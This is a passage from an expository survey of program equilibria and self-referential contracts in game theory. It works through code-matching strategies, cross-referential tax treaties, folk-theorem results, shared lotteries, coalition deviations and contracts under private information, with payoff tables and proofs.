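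Howard contrasts this with a program that J. Graaskamp entered in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It tried to tell from its opponent's first 56 moves whether it was playing a copy of itself. In a single-round game, a program can tell this only from its opponent's code.

Shortly before his article went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently obtained the same result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory, the study of what machines can compute. They add that McAfee's strategy and Howard's would have defected against each other because their source code differs.

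Peters and Szentes credit two further papers with constructing machines that refer to themselves or to each other in game theory, though both papers reach different kinds of results. Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990) proves that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. For example, in a game where one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to mismatch, no matching machine is perfect. An opposing machine can use the recursion theorem to obtain its own text, run the matching machine on that text, and do the opposite. The matching machine then either gives the wrong answer or never answers. CliqueBot avoids this difficulty because it doesn't try to predict what its opponent will do.

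In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) considers two players who use computable algorithms that both know. He shows that rational play is possible if we consider only certain solvable games and opponents whose algorithms are also rational, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, so a machine's ability to refer to itself is not enough to produce cooperation, which also depends on what the machine does with its own text.

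### What the free variable adds

Tennenholtz's program is the shortest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it amounts to the test "IF P1 = P2", followed by cooperation if the test passes and defection otherwise, where P1 and P2 are the files the two players submitted. For games with more players, he uses the expression MY PROGRAM to refer to the text of the program containing it. His programs don't need a template or a quotation because the computer that runs them supplies both texts.

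This assumption is reasonable for computers, which can easily give a program its own file, but it makes the cooperative equilibrium depend on a feature the game's designer chose to include. Peters and Szentes show that the language of arithmetic already contains a self-matching strategy, even if a strategy receives only the opponent's code number. Removing MY PROGRAM from the language would therefore not prevent code matching as long as players can still write the three steps of decoding, filling and encoding.

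This adds little to the earlier work when two players want to submit the same text. Howard's BASIC program has no special word for itself either, and Peters and Szentes acknowledge that the construction with Turing machines is "essentially identical" to theirs. They also say that their formalism isn't needed to understand the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the general game of their 2009 paper, each contract receives the code numbers of all the players' contracts, including its own, so with two players a contract could compare the two numbers, as Tennenholtz's program compares the two files.

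The free variable is more useful when the players need different texts. If state A is to exempt B's residents fully and B is to exempt A's only in part, a law that checks for an exact copy of itself works only if both states adopt one text that covers both roles. Otherwise, each law has to identify the other, so neither can be completed first and have its code number copied into the other. But both states can write their templates first, and the templates' code numbers are then available before either law is complete.

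## Different targets for different players

Peters and Szentes give no payoffs for the unequal treaty, in which A exempts fully and B partly, but invented numbers can show why two states might want it. Suppose a full exemption by A lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises B's by 3, while a partial one lowers A's by 1 and raises B's by 1. A full exemption by B lowers B's payoff by 6 and raises A's by 5, while a partial one lowers B's by 2 and raises A's by 4. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

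| | B exempts fully | B exempts partly | B doesn't exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A exempts fully** | 3, −3 | 2, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A exempts partly** | 4, −5 | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A doesn't exempt** | 5, −6 | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Without a treaty, neither state exempts anyone and both get 0. Both get more than 0 only when A exempts fully and B exempts partly.

A single self-matching law can't produce that cell, because both copies would receive the same code number and prescribe the same action. It can produce only the three diagonal cells, where B gets −3, −1 or 0. The two laws must instead refer to each other, and Peters and Szentes call such contracts cross-referential.

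### Two templates, filled at the same time

Each state writes a template with two blanks, $x$ for the code number of A's template and $y$ for the code number of B's:

$$a_{x,y}(n) = \begin{cases} \text{full} & \text{if } n = [\langle y\rangle(x,y)],\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad b_{x,y}(n) = \begin{cases} \text{partial} & \text{if } n = [\langle x\rangle(x,y)],\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

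Here $\langle y\rangle(x,y)$ is the earlier substitution step with two blanks. It decodes $y$, then writes both $x$ and $y$ into the resulting text. Let $k$ be the code number of A's template and $l$ that of B's. A writes $k$ and $l$ into its template and submits the result, $a_{k,l}$. B does the same with its own template and submits $b_{k,l}$.

A's law finds its target by decoding $l$, which gives B's template, and writing $k$ and $l into the template's blanks. The result is $b_{k,l}$, the law that B submitted. B's law decodes $k$ to get A's template, fills it with the same two numbers and gets $a_{k,l}$. Each law therefore has the other as its target, and A exempts fully while B exempts partly.

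Each template needs both blanks because each finished law contains both numbers. If A's law substituted only $l$ into B's template, a blank would remain, and A's target would be a text that B can't submit.

With strings, a version of `fill` that puts its second argument in place of `@` and its third in place of `#` produces the two laws in four lines:

```
a = 'a = @; b = #; if opponent == fill(b, a, b) then FULL else NONE'
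b = 'a = @; b = #; if opponent == fill(a, a, b) then PARTIAL else NONE'
law_A = fill(a, a, b)
law_B = fill(b, a, b)
```

The pair is an equilibrium. A gets 2 from the treaty. If A submits any other text, the exemption in B's law no longer applies and A gets at most 0. B gets 1 from the treaty and at most 0 from submitting any other text.

### What contracts can support in any game

With $m$ players, Peters and Szentes use $m$ templates with $m$ blanks each, one blank per player, and fill them all with the same $m$ code numbers. Each contract rebuilds the text that each player was supposed to submit and checks who has submitted something else. Player $i$'s contract then prescribes

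$$\begin{cases} a_i^* & \text{unless exactly one player mismatches,}\\ a_i^{j} & \text{if player } j \text{ is the only one who mismatches.}\end{cases}$$

The action $a_i^*$ is player $i$'s part in the agreed outcome, and $a_i^{j}$ is player $i$'s part in punishing player $j$. The punishment is the one that holds $j$ to the minmax payoff,

$$\underline{u}_j = \min_{a_{-j}} \; \max_{a_j} \; u_j(a_j, a_{-j}),$$

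where $a_{-j}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $j$. This is the lowest payoff that the others can force on $j$ when $j$ responds as well as possible. In the treaty it is 0 for both states, because a state whose residents get no exemption does best by giving none.

The contracts in this general game may leave a player several permitted actions. Once everyone has seen the contracts, the players choose simultaneously from their permitted actions. Peters and Szentes require these choices to be best replies. They prove that an action profile (one action for each player) is the outcome of a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, if and only if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff.

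The construction above gives one half of the proof. If everyone submits the intended contract, all the code numbers match and the players take the agreed actions. If only player $j$ submits a different contract, that contract's code number differs from the intended one, so all the other players carry out the punishment. Whatever $j$'s new contract permits, $j$ gets at most $\underline{u}_j$, which is no more than the agreed payoff.

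The other half is that no equilibrium gives player $i$ less than $\underline{u}_i$. Player $i$ can always offer a contract that permits every action, using a formula that states only that each number equals itself, which is always true. The other contracts may respond by restricting the other players, but player $i$ can still choose the best reply to whatever they do. The others are choosing from some or all of their original actions, so they can't push player $i$ below $\underline{u}_i$. If an equilibrium gave player $i$ less than that, player $i$ would gain by switching to this contract.

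Player $i$ needs the fully permissive contract here because, if the contract fixed a single action, the other contracts could read that action and respond with whatever hurts player $i$ most.

### One program that covers every role

Tennenholtz handles unequal roles with a single program that all $n$ players submit. The program uses the expression MY INDEX to identify its owner. It stores a table of each player's part in the agreed outcome and in punishing each of the others. It then compares the other players' files with MY PROGRAM in order. At the first mismatch, it plays its owner's part in punishing that player and stops. If all the files match, it plays its owner's part in the agreed outcome.

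Under this method both states would enact the same law, with one clause that gives the first state full exemption and another that gives the second partial exemption. A single law is simpler to write than a pair of laws that refer to each other, but this method relies on the computer to give each program its owner's number. Peters and Szentes instead write the difference between the roles into the texts.

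The two results also set different thresholds, because Tennenholtz's programs can return probabilities. Consider a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match, Player 2 wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. A player who responds well to any fixed choice wins, so the pure-strategy minmax payoff is 1 for both. Every combination of choices gives one player 0, so Peters and Szentes's theorem supports none of them. But a punisher who tosses a coin holds the opponent to an expected payoff of ½. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program that both toss coins are therefore an equilibrium, and each player expects ½.

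Peters and Szentes extend their result to players who randomize at the second stage. Randomizing also allows harsher punishments. A punisher's contract leaves several actions open, and the punisher chooses among them at random. This works only if the random choice is a best reply within the actions the contracts permit.

Tennenholtz concludes that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that the players can reach with independent strategies and that give everyone at least the minmax payoff. His printed proof only shows how to construct equilibria with these payoffs, and Peters and Szentes object that it doesn't rule out equilibria in which someone gets less. With two players, von Neumann's minimax theorem rules these out. Each player has a fixed, possibly random, strategy that secures the minmax payoff even against an opponent who knows it, and can always submit a program that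 plays it. This argument fails with three or more players because opponents who read that program might coordinate their replies.

### Sharing a lottery without a mediator

Some attractive outcomes require the players' random choices to depend on each other. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a contest in which each player fights or relinquishes:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
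|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A player who fights gets at least 2, so the only cell that gives both players their minmax payoff is the one where both fight. If a coin flip decided who fights and who relinquishes, each would expect 5. Players who randomize independently can't both expect 5. If each fights with probability $p$, each expects $10p(1-p) + 2p^2 = 10p - 8p^2$, which is at most 3⅛, when $p = ⅝$.

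In a repeated game, the players could take turns. For a single round, Kalai and colleagues let each player submit a device with three parts: a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions agree, the devices add the two numbers, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome. In the contest, Player 1 might fight alone if the fractional part is below ½, and Player 2 otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so Player 1 fights and Player 2 relinquishes.

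Neither player can bias this lottery. If Player 1 draws a number uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniformly random whatever number Player 2 submits, and vice versa. A player who describes a different lottery triggers the opponent's fallback action, here fighting, and gets at most 2 instead of 5. The result covers every lottery over outcomes that gives both players at least their minmax payoff in expectation.

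Reading the other player's device causes trouble when the punishment has to be random. In a variant of the contest, players can fight in two styles. When both fight, one player gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match, while the other gets 1 if they differ and 3 if they match. A player can hold an opponent to an average of 2 only by choosing a style at random. But if the chosen style is written into the device, an opponent whose device could read it would get 3. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from the permitted set. Tennenholtz's programs don't need this restriction, because they return probabilities and the style is drawn later. But his result doesn't let players randomize over which program they submit, so if both players are to get the same payoff in this variant, it gives each at most 3⅛.

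Peters and Szentes show that definable contracts can implement the same shared lotteries for any number of players, as long as all the probabilities are rational. The players then randomize over which contract to offer.

### When two players deviate together

An equilibrium only has to withstand a change by one player. Suppose each of three players can contribute to a common project. A contribution takes 5 from the contributor's payoff and adds 2 to every player's, including the contributor's. If all three contribute, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. A player who didn't contribute while the other two did would get 4, so contributing needs enforcement. The minmax payoff is 0, because a player whose partners contribute nothing does best by contributing nothing.

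With Peters and Szentes's contracts, each player contributes unless exactly one player submits a text that doesn't match.

| Players who submit another text | Who contributes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 1 each |
| One | Nobody | 0 each |
| Two | The remaining player | 2 for each deviator, −3 for the remaining player |

A lone deviator loses 1, so the contracts are an equilibrium. But two players who deviate together each gain 1, because the third player's contract detects two mismatches and goes back to the agreed action. The theorem still holds, because its proof only has to cover one deviator at a time.

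Changing the clause so that a player contributes if and only if nobody mismatches repairs this. Two deviators now face a player who contributes nothing. Each contribution they make costs 5 and returns only 4 to the two of them, so they can't get more than 0 in total. If all three deviate, each contribution adds 1 to their total, so they can't get more than 3 in total and can't all improve on 1. The repaired contracts are therefore a strong equilibrium, one from which no group can deviate so that all its members gain. Tennenholtz's program would also deter the pair in this game, because it punishes the lowest-numbered deviator it finds and the punishment is the same for everyone.

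Other games can't be fixed so simply. In a three-player game from Cooper and colleagues, Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Players 2 and 3 cooperate and Player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

Suppose Player 2 alone deviates and defects. The others can limit Player 2's payoff to 5 only if Player 3 also defects and Player 1 takes 3 from Player 2. If Player 1 took from Player 3 instead, Player 2 would get 11. The punishers must therefore know who deviated, and contracts with a separate target for each player give them this information.

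If Players 2 and 3 both deviate and defect, they share 16, compared with 12 under the agreement. If Player 1's contract does nothing in that case, each of them gets 8. If it always takes from Player 2, then Player 2 can defect for certain and Player 3 with probability ½, for expected payoffs of 6.5 and 8.5. By symmetry, always taking from Player 3 does no better. No fixed response, even a random one, prevents both from gaining. To deter them, a contract would have to adjust its response to what the two new texts do.

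### Agreeing on the targets

An obvious objection to these theorems is that they allow too many equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria, and Tennenholtz's programs add a range of unequal ones. For example, Player 1 might always cooperate while Player 2 cooperates with probability ⅓. Player 1 then expects 1, the same as from mutual defection, and Player 2 expects 4⅓. Each player expects at least their minmax payoff, so the programs can enforce this arrangement too.

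Some of the new equilibria are worse for everyone than the original game's equilibrium. Suppose each of two players can pay 1 to make the other lose 3. Without programs, neither would pay and both would get 0. With programs, both players can submit the same program, which pays with probability ½ if the other program's text matches its own and pays for certain if it doesn't. Both then expect −2, and neither gains by switching to a different program, because that would leave them with at most the minmax payoff of −3. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) raises this problem for games in which players see each other's full code, and concludes that transparency can make equilibrium selection very difficult.

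Players who both want to agree can still fail to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives the players 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get 0. Suppose each player expects the other to submit a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but yields to any program that always insists on its own. The best reply is to submit a program that always insists. If both players do this, one program chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and they don't meet, because each player chose the best reply to a program the other didn't submit.

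Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, and they suggest that players talk first. They imagine a real estate office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Without communication the two would hardly ever pick the same contract, but a non-binding conversation would probably be enough. Talking works well when the parties mainly need to settle on the same text, but it helps less with the meeting, where each side has a reason to hold out for its own slot.

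They also suggest offering a smaller set of devices that yields only fair outcomes or only Pareto-efficient ones, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. Somebody has to choose that protocol, so the players' problem becomes a designer's problem. Peters and Szentes's objection to choosing the contracts to get the answer applies here too.

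*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proposes giving the programs less information. Each one sees only a noisy measure of how different the two are, and cooperates if that number is at or below a threshold. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers their threshold by a small amount $d$, the difference rises by $d$, so their probability of cooperating falls by $2d$ and their opponent's falls by $d$. The player gains $2d$ from cooperating less but loses $3d$ because the opponent cooperates less, so lowering the threshold leaves them worse off.

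With a suitable measure of difference, this approach supports one Pareto-optimal equilibrium payoff, the same for both players. The proof covers symmetric games in which each player's action contributes a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't meet this condition, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The players still have to avoid equilibria in which both always defect. If a designer may choose any measure of difference, the range of possible outcomes is as wide as before.

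DiGiovanni and colleagues instead accept that players will sometimes miscoordinate, and they try to limit the damage. Each player submits a default program together with a routine for renegotiation. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome and both routines accept the same improvement, the programs carry it out. In the meeting example, both might accept slot 3 instead of no meeting. To avoid a new disagreement over which improvement to accept, each routine returns a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other player's program, and a fixed rule selects an outcome that is in both sets.

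They show that each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee everyone at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The added outcomes never give the opponent more than that minimum, unless the opponent already had more, so offering them doesn't weaken a player's bargaining position. For the meeting, each player is guaranteed 1, the payoff from slot 3. The guarantee depends on both players being certain that the other's program won't punish the offer, and in general it can't be raised. It achieves nothing by itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates alone there gets 0, and that outcome is efficient, so the guarantee is 0, which is less than the payoff from mutual defection.

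Peters and Szentes ask whether players who write their own contracts can achieve whatever a central designer could arrange for them, so for their purposes a large set of equilibria is welcome. The theorem shows that players can do this if everyone knows everyone's payoffs and anyone may refuse to take part, but the result changes when players have private information.

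## Targets when a player has private information

In many agreements, one side knows something that matters to both, such as its own costs or the strength of its army. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. Types are drawn at random before play, and everyone knows the probabilities, but each player sees only their own type. These are called Bayesian games because players use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs about each other's types.

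The best agreement may require one player to act on information that only the other has. Peters and Szentes handle this with a contract that lists several targets. Player 1 submits a different contract for each of their possible types, and Player 2's contract names an action for the code number of each of these contracts. Player 2's action can therefore vary with Player 1's type, even though it depends only on the text of Player 1's contract.

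### One target for each type

In their first example, Player 1 has one of two equally likely types and chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$. Player 2 has no private information and chooses $b_1$ or $b_2$. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Type 1, $b_1$ | Type 1, $b_2$ | Type 2, $b_1$ | Type 2, $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players want to reach $(a_1, b_1)$ when Player 1 has type 1 and $(a_2, b_2)$ when Player 1 has type 2, so that each gets 3. Player 2 doesn't know the type, and it wouldn't help for Player 1 to announce it. If Player 2 knew the type was 1 and expected $a_1$, Player 2 would choose $b_2$ and get 4. Similarly, with type 2, Player 2 would choose $b_1$ and get 4.

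A mechanism designer, or central authority, could ask Player 1 for their type and then tell both players what to do. Player 1 would answer truthfully, because a false report would lower their payoff from 3 to 0.

The players can get the same result with three contracts. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the code numbers of the contracts for Player 1's two types, and $n^*$ the code number of Player 2's contract.

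| Contract | Response to a target | Response to any other text |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, type 1 | $a_1$ if the code number is $n^*$ | $a_2$ |
| Player 1, type 2 | $a_2$ if the code number is $n^*$ | $a_1$ |
| Player 2 | $b_1$ if it is $m_1$, $b_2$ if it is $m_2$ | either action |

The players write these contracts as in the tax treaty, but with three templates of three blanks each. Player 2's template, for example, is

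$$c_{x_1,x_2,y}(n) = \begin{cases} \{b_1\} & \text{if } n = [\langle x_1\rangle(x_1,x_2,y)],\\ \{b_2\} & \text{if } n = [\langle x_2\rangle(x_1,x_2,y)],\\ \{b_1,b_2\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The curly brackets contain the permitted actions. In the last case Player 2 chooses between them after seeing Player 1's contract.

If both players submit these contracts, each gets 3. Player 1 can't get more than 3 with either type, so has no reason to deviate. If Player 2 submits any other text, type 1 plays $a_2$ and type 2 plays $a_1$. Player 2 then gets 0 from either action, even after working out Player 1's type.

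This punishment matters more than Peters and Szentes suggest. They put Player 2's expected payoff without contracts at 3/2, but their table gives 7/2. In the equilibrium they describe, type 1 plays $a_1$, type 2 plays $a_2$ and Player 2 tosses a coin. Each of Player 2's actions then gives 3 against one type and 4 against the other. Player 2 would therefore prefer no agreement, and accepts this one only because Player 1's contracts punish every alternative.

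### When the contracts reveal too much

The second example changes some of the payoffs, and contracts now do worse than a designer.

| | Type 1, $b_1$ | Type 1, $b_2$ | Type 2, $b_1$ | Type 2, $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players again want $(a_1, b_1)$ for type 1 and $(a_2, b_2)$ for type 2. A designer can still arrange this, since a false report would lower Player 1's payoff from 3 to 2. If Player 2 refuses to take part, they play the game without contracts. In one of its equilibria, both players toss coins and Player 2's expected payoff is 5/2, less than 3.

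With contracts, Player 2's action can depend on Player 1's type only if the two types submit different contracts. But then Player 2 can deviate to a contract that permits both $b_1$ and $b_2$, learn the type from Player 1's contract, and choose afterwards.

Suppose Player 1 has type 1 and responds to the deviation by playing $a_1$ with probability $\pi$. Player 2's expected payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned} b_1&: \; 3\pi + 4(1-\pi) = 4 - \pi,\\ b_2&: \; 4\pi - (1-\pi) = 5\pi - 1. \end{aligned}$$

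Player 2 takes the better of the two and gets $\max(4-\pi,\; 5\pi-1)$. As $\pi$ rises, $4-\pi$ falls and $5\pi-1$ rises, so the maximum is lowest where they are equal. Setting $4-\pi = 5\pi-1$ gives $\pi = 5/6$ and a payoff of 19/6, about 3.17. For type 2 the two payoffs are $4-5\pi$ and $3+\pi$. They are equal at $\pi = 1/6$, where the payoff is again 19/6.

Player 2 therefore gets at least 19/6 by deviating, whatever the type and however Player 1 punishes. That is more than 3, so no contracts can support the agreement.

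The difference is what Player 2 knows at the time of the punishment. Suppose Player 1 tosses a coin. Against type 1, $b_1$ gives Player 2 an expected 7/2 and $b_2$ gives 3/2, while against type 2 these payoffs are reversed. A Player 2 who doesn't know the type expects 5/2 from either action, but one who has learned the type from Player 1's contract can pick the action that gives 7/2. Peters and Szentes conclude that when players have private information, contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer can.

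### Which agreements contracts can support

A player can reveal less by submitting the same contract for several types. A deviator then learns only that the player's type is in that group. But the other players' contracts can't respond differently to types within the group. The player can still act on the exact type later if the contract leaves more than one action open.

According to the general theorem of Peters and Szentes, contracts can support an outcome if and only if there is some way to group each player's types, and some choice of permitted actions and punishments, that meets two conditions:

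- No type gains by submitting the contract meant for another of the same player's types, even when it then picks the best action this contract permits.
- No type gains by submitting any other contract, including one whose permitted actions depend on what the other players' contracts reveal.

Peters and Szentes's third example, as printed in 2009, violates the condition about other types' contracts. It adds a third type to the game above. Types 1 and 2 share a contract, and when either occurs, both players toss coins. When type 3 occurs, the players choose $(a_2, b_2)$. Types 1 and 2 each have an expected payoff of 1. If either submitted type 3's contract instead, the outcome would be $(a_2, b_2)$, which gives type 1 a payoff of 2 and type 2 a payoff of 3. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

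In Szentes's restatement of the published version of the theorem, contracts can support exactly what a designer could achieve if all reports were public and anyone who refused to take part could base their actions on the others' reports.

### Why one punishment is enough

Contracts can read a deviator's text, so they might be able to fit the punishment to the deviation and push the deviator's payoff very low. In the game of heads or tails, where Player 1 wins by matching, Player 2's contract could prescribe tails against the text "heads" and heads against the text "tails".

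However, Player 1 can use the trick from Anderlini's argument and write a contract that computes what Player 2's contract prescribes against Player 1's contract, and then does the same. Player 1 therefore wins whatever Player 2's contract prescribes.

Peters and Szentes generalize this. They prove that for any contracts the other players submit, there is a fixed punishment that a deviator can always draw, whatever the deviator wants to commit to. The proof is by contradiction:

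1. Suppose no such punishment exists. Then for every punishment $p$ there is some commitment $F(p)$ that the deviator can't carry out while drawing $p$.
2. The deviator writes a template that rebuilds its own finished text, calculates the punishment $p$ that the other contracts prescribe against that text, and commits to $F(p)$.
3. The deviator fills the template with its own code number. The finished contract draws some punishment $p$ and carries out $F(p)$, which step 1 says is impossible.

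The deviator can include the other players' contracts in the template because each contract is a formula of arithmetic. This is where the proof relies on contracts being definable.

A deviator can choose to face this one punishment, so an equilibrium has to deter every deviation with it. Tailoring the contracts' response to the deviation therefore adds nothing. The punishment may still vary with the punishers' types, to the extent that their contracts reveal those types. It may also allow several actions, and the punishers' final choice among these can depend on what the deviator did.

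### When the leak does no harm

Contracts can achieve the same outcomes as the designer when players have independent private values, meaning that each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions but only on that player's own type, and that knowing one's own type gives no information about anyone else's. Economists often model auctions this way, with each bidder knowing what the item is worth to them.

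Suppose a designer would punish a bidder who stays out by having the others choose actions that depend on their types. The bidder doesn't know those types, so the others' actions are a lottery to the bidder. With contracts, the others can draw their actions from that same lottery regardless of their types. Reading the contracts may reveal the types, but this doesn't help the bidder predict the others' actions, and the types don't directly affect the bidder's payoff. The bidder therefore gets no more by deviating from the contracts than by refusing the designer's offer.

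In this proof the contracts let the punishers take any action, and nothing ensures that drawing from the lottery is in their interest. The result is therefore weaker if punishments must be best replies. Peters and Szentes suggest that similar results hold in some other settings, such as trade, where losing the chance to trade may hurt a player whatever they learn about the others.

*Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* studies games with independent private values. Under an additional condition on punishments, which public good games satisfy, players can use commitments in a single round to get any equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game. Commitments can also allow payoffs that are not equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game.

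### Disclosing a type only to a matching contract

The leak in the second example occurs because Player 1 can tell Player 2 the type only through its contract, which a deviator can also read. Several later papers change this assumption.

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, shows that players can obtain every payoff that is feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. A payoff is incentive compatible if no type gains by pretending to be another, and interim individually rational if each type expects at least the payoff the other players could hold it to without revealing their own types.

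The agreement in the second example meets both conditions. Player 1 loses by misreporting and can hold an uninformed Player 2 to a payoff of 3/2 by playing $a_2$ with type 1 and $a_1$ with type 2. Either of Player 2's actions then gives 4 against one type and −1 against the other. This stronger result holds for a less general set of contracts. Celik and Peters (2014) point out in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges restricts the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress, whereas Peters and Szentes admit every contract that can be written as a finite text.

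*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adds a second function to each player's device. One function selects the action and the other determines whether to reveal the player's type to each opponent, and both depend on the opponents' devices. In the second example, both types of Player 1 could submit the same device. If Player 2's device matches, Player 1's device reveals the type and the players carry out the agreement. Otherwise, Player 1's device reveals nothing and punishes Player 2, whose expected payoff is then 3/2 instead of at least 19/6.

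DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that players can prove their types, for example by admitting inspectors. This makes the incentive compatibility condition unnecessary, since nobody can pretend to be another type.

Their main example is a territorial dispute. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. For illustration, suppose that country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, that winning is worth 1, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 believes there is a 0.6 probability that country 2's army is strong.

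A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war and a weak one expects 0.3. If country 1 offers 0.7, both types accept and country 1 keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, only the weak type accepts. Country 1 then keeps 0.7 with probability 0.4 and gets 0.1 from war with probability 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

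A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength, but inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.7 and attack the weak point anyway. If that attack reduces country 2's payoff by 0.2, revealing its strength leaves it with 0.5 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering 0.8 to a strong country and 0.4 to a weak one. Both types of country 2 then get 0.1 more than before, and country 1 expects 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.34. Forges's theorem doesn't cover this agreement, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong if nobody could check.

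If inspectors could verify the army's strength without finding the weak point, conditional disclosure would be unnecessary, because a strong country would let them in and country 1 would infer that any country that refused was weak. Conditional disclosure matters when a player cannot reveal the useful information without also revealing exploitable information. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect this problem with AI systems that would have to share their whole source code or all of a neural network's parameters.

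A device can also expose its owner's private information if the program's text contains it, because an opponent can read the text before any function determines whether to reveal the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping this information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a sealed environment that releases only what the devices permit.

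### Contracts between parties with nothing to hide

Szentes avoids the leak with a common agency model, in which several principals, such as firms, offer contracts to the same agents, such as customers. Only the agents have private types, so a principal's contract can't reveal private information about the principal. The agents send private messages after the principals have offered their contracts.

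In one of his examples, two firms produce at no cost and sell to a consumer who is one of two equally likely types. Type A values firm 1's good at 9 and firm 2's at 8.5, and type B's values are reversed. If both firms charge 9, each type buys from its preferred firm and each firm expects 4.5. Without a threat, either firm would undercut the other, because it could sell to both types by charging slightly less than 8.5.

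But suppose each contract sets a price of 9 if the other firm's contract matches and 0 otherwise. A firm that deviates then faces a competitor whose good is free. It can sell only to the buyer type that prefers its good, for at most 0.5, so it expects to earn at most 0.25.

Szentes shows that in markets where each customer deals with only one firm, contracts that depend on each other let the firms act as a monopolist. He therefore recommends banning such contracts in those markets. As in his paper with Peters, punishments can depend on who deviated but not on how they deviated.

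His model lets customers report privately to firms, but firms don't send private information to customers. *Private disclosures* shows that this restriction matters in models of competing principals, because principals who can inform agents privately may be able to guarantee themselves a higher payoff. Equilibria that rely on pushing them below that payoff then no longer hold.

### When a leak helps

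Celik and Peters remove the enforceable punishments. If the players' contracts don't agree, all of them are void and each player may choose any action. A contract can still affect what happens after a disagreement, because it may have revealed the type of the player offering it.

Peters and Szentes's first example shows how this can help. If Player 1's contract reveals nothing and the players fail to agree, Player 2 expects 7/2, so Player 2 would refuse an agreement worth 3. If the contract instead reveals that Player 1 has type 1, Player 2 would play $b_2$ if there were any chance of $a_1$. That would give Player 1 −1, so Player 1 plays $a_2$ and both get 0. The payoffs are the same if the contract reveals type 2. Revealing the type therefore lowers Player 2's payoff from refusing to 0, which makes the agreement worth accepting.

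In Celik and Peters's example, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each knows only its own costs. Suppose each possible cost is equally likely. If neither firm's contract reveals anything, a low-cost firm 1 expects a profit of 196 after a disagreement. If firm 2's contract reveals its cost, firm 1 makes 256 when that cost is high and about 128 when it is low, an average of about 192, so refusal becomes slightly less attractive to firm 1.

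A designer can't use this effect if they can't enforce punishments and every type must accept their offer, because nobody reveals anything before the agreement starts. Celik and Peters therefore find that players who write their own contracts can support more outcomes than such a designer can.

The players can also wait until their contracts agree before revealing their types. They then send messages about their types, and these messages determine the actions. In the second example, Player 1 can offer the same contract whatever its type and report the type only after Player 2 has accepted. If disagreement leads to the equilibrium in which both players toss coins, Player 2 expects 5/2 from refusing, so it accepts the contract and gets 3.

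This depends on Player 2 being bound before hearing the report. *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) studies the opposite order, in which the players talk without a mediator and can still reject the contract afterward.

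## Matching the text or matching the behaviour

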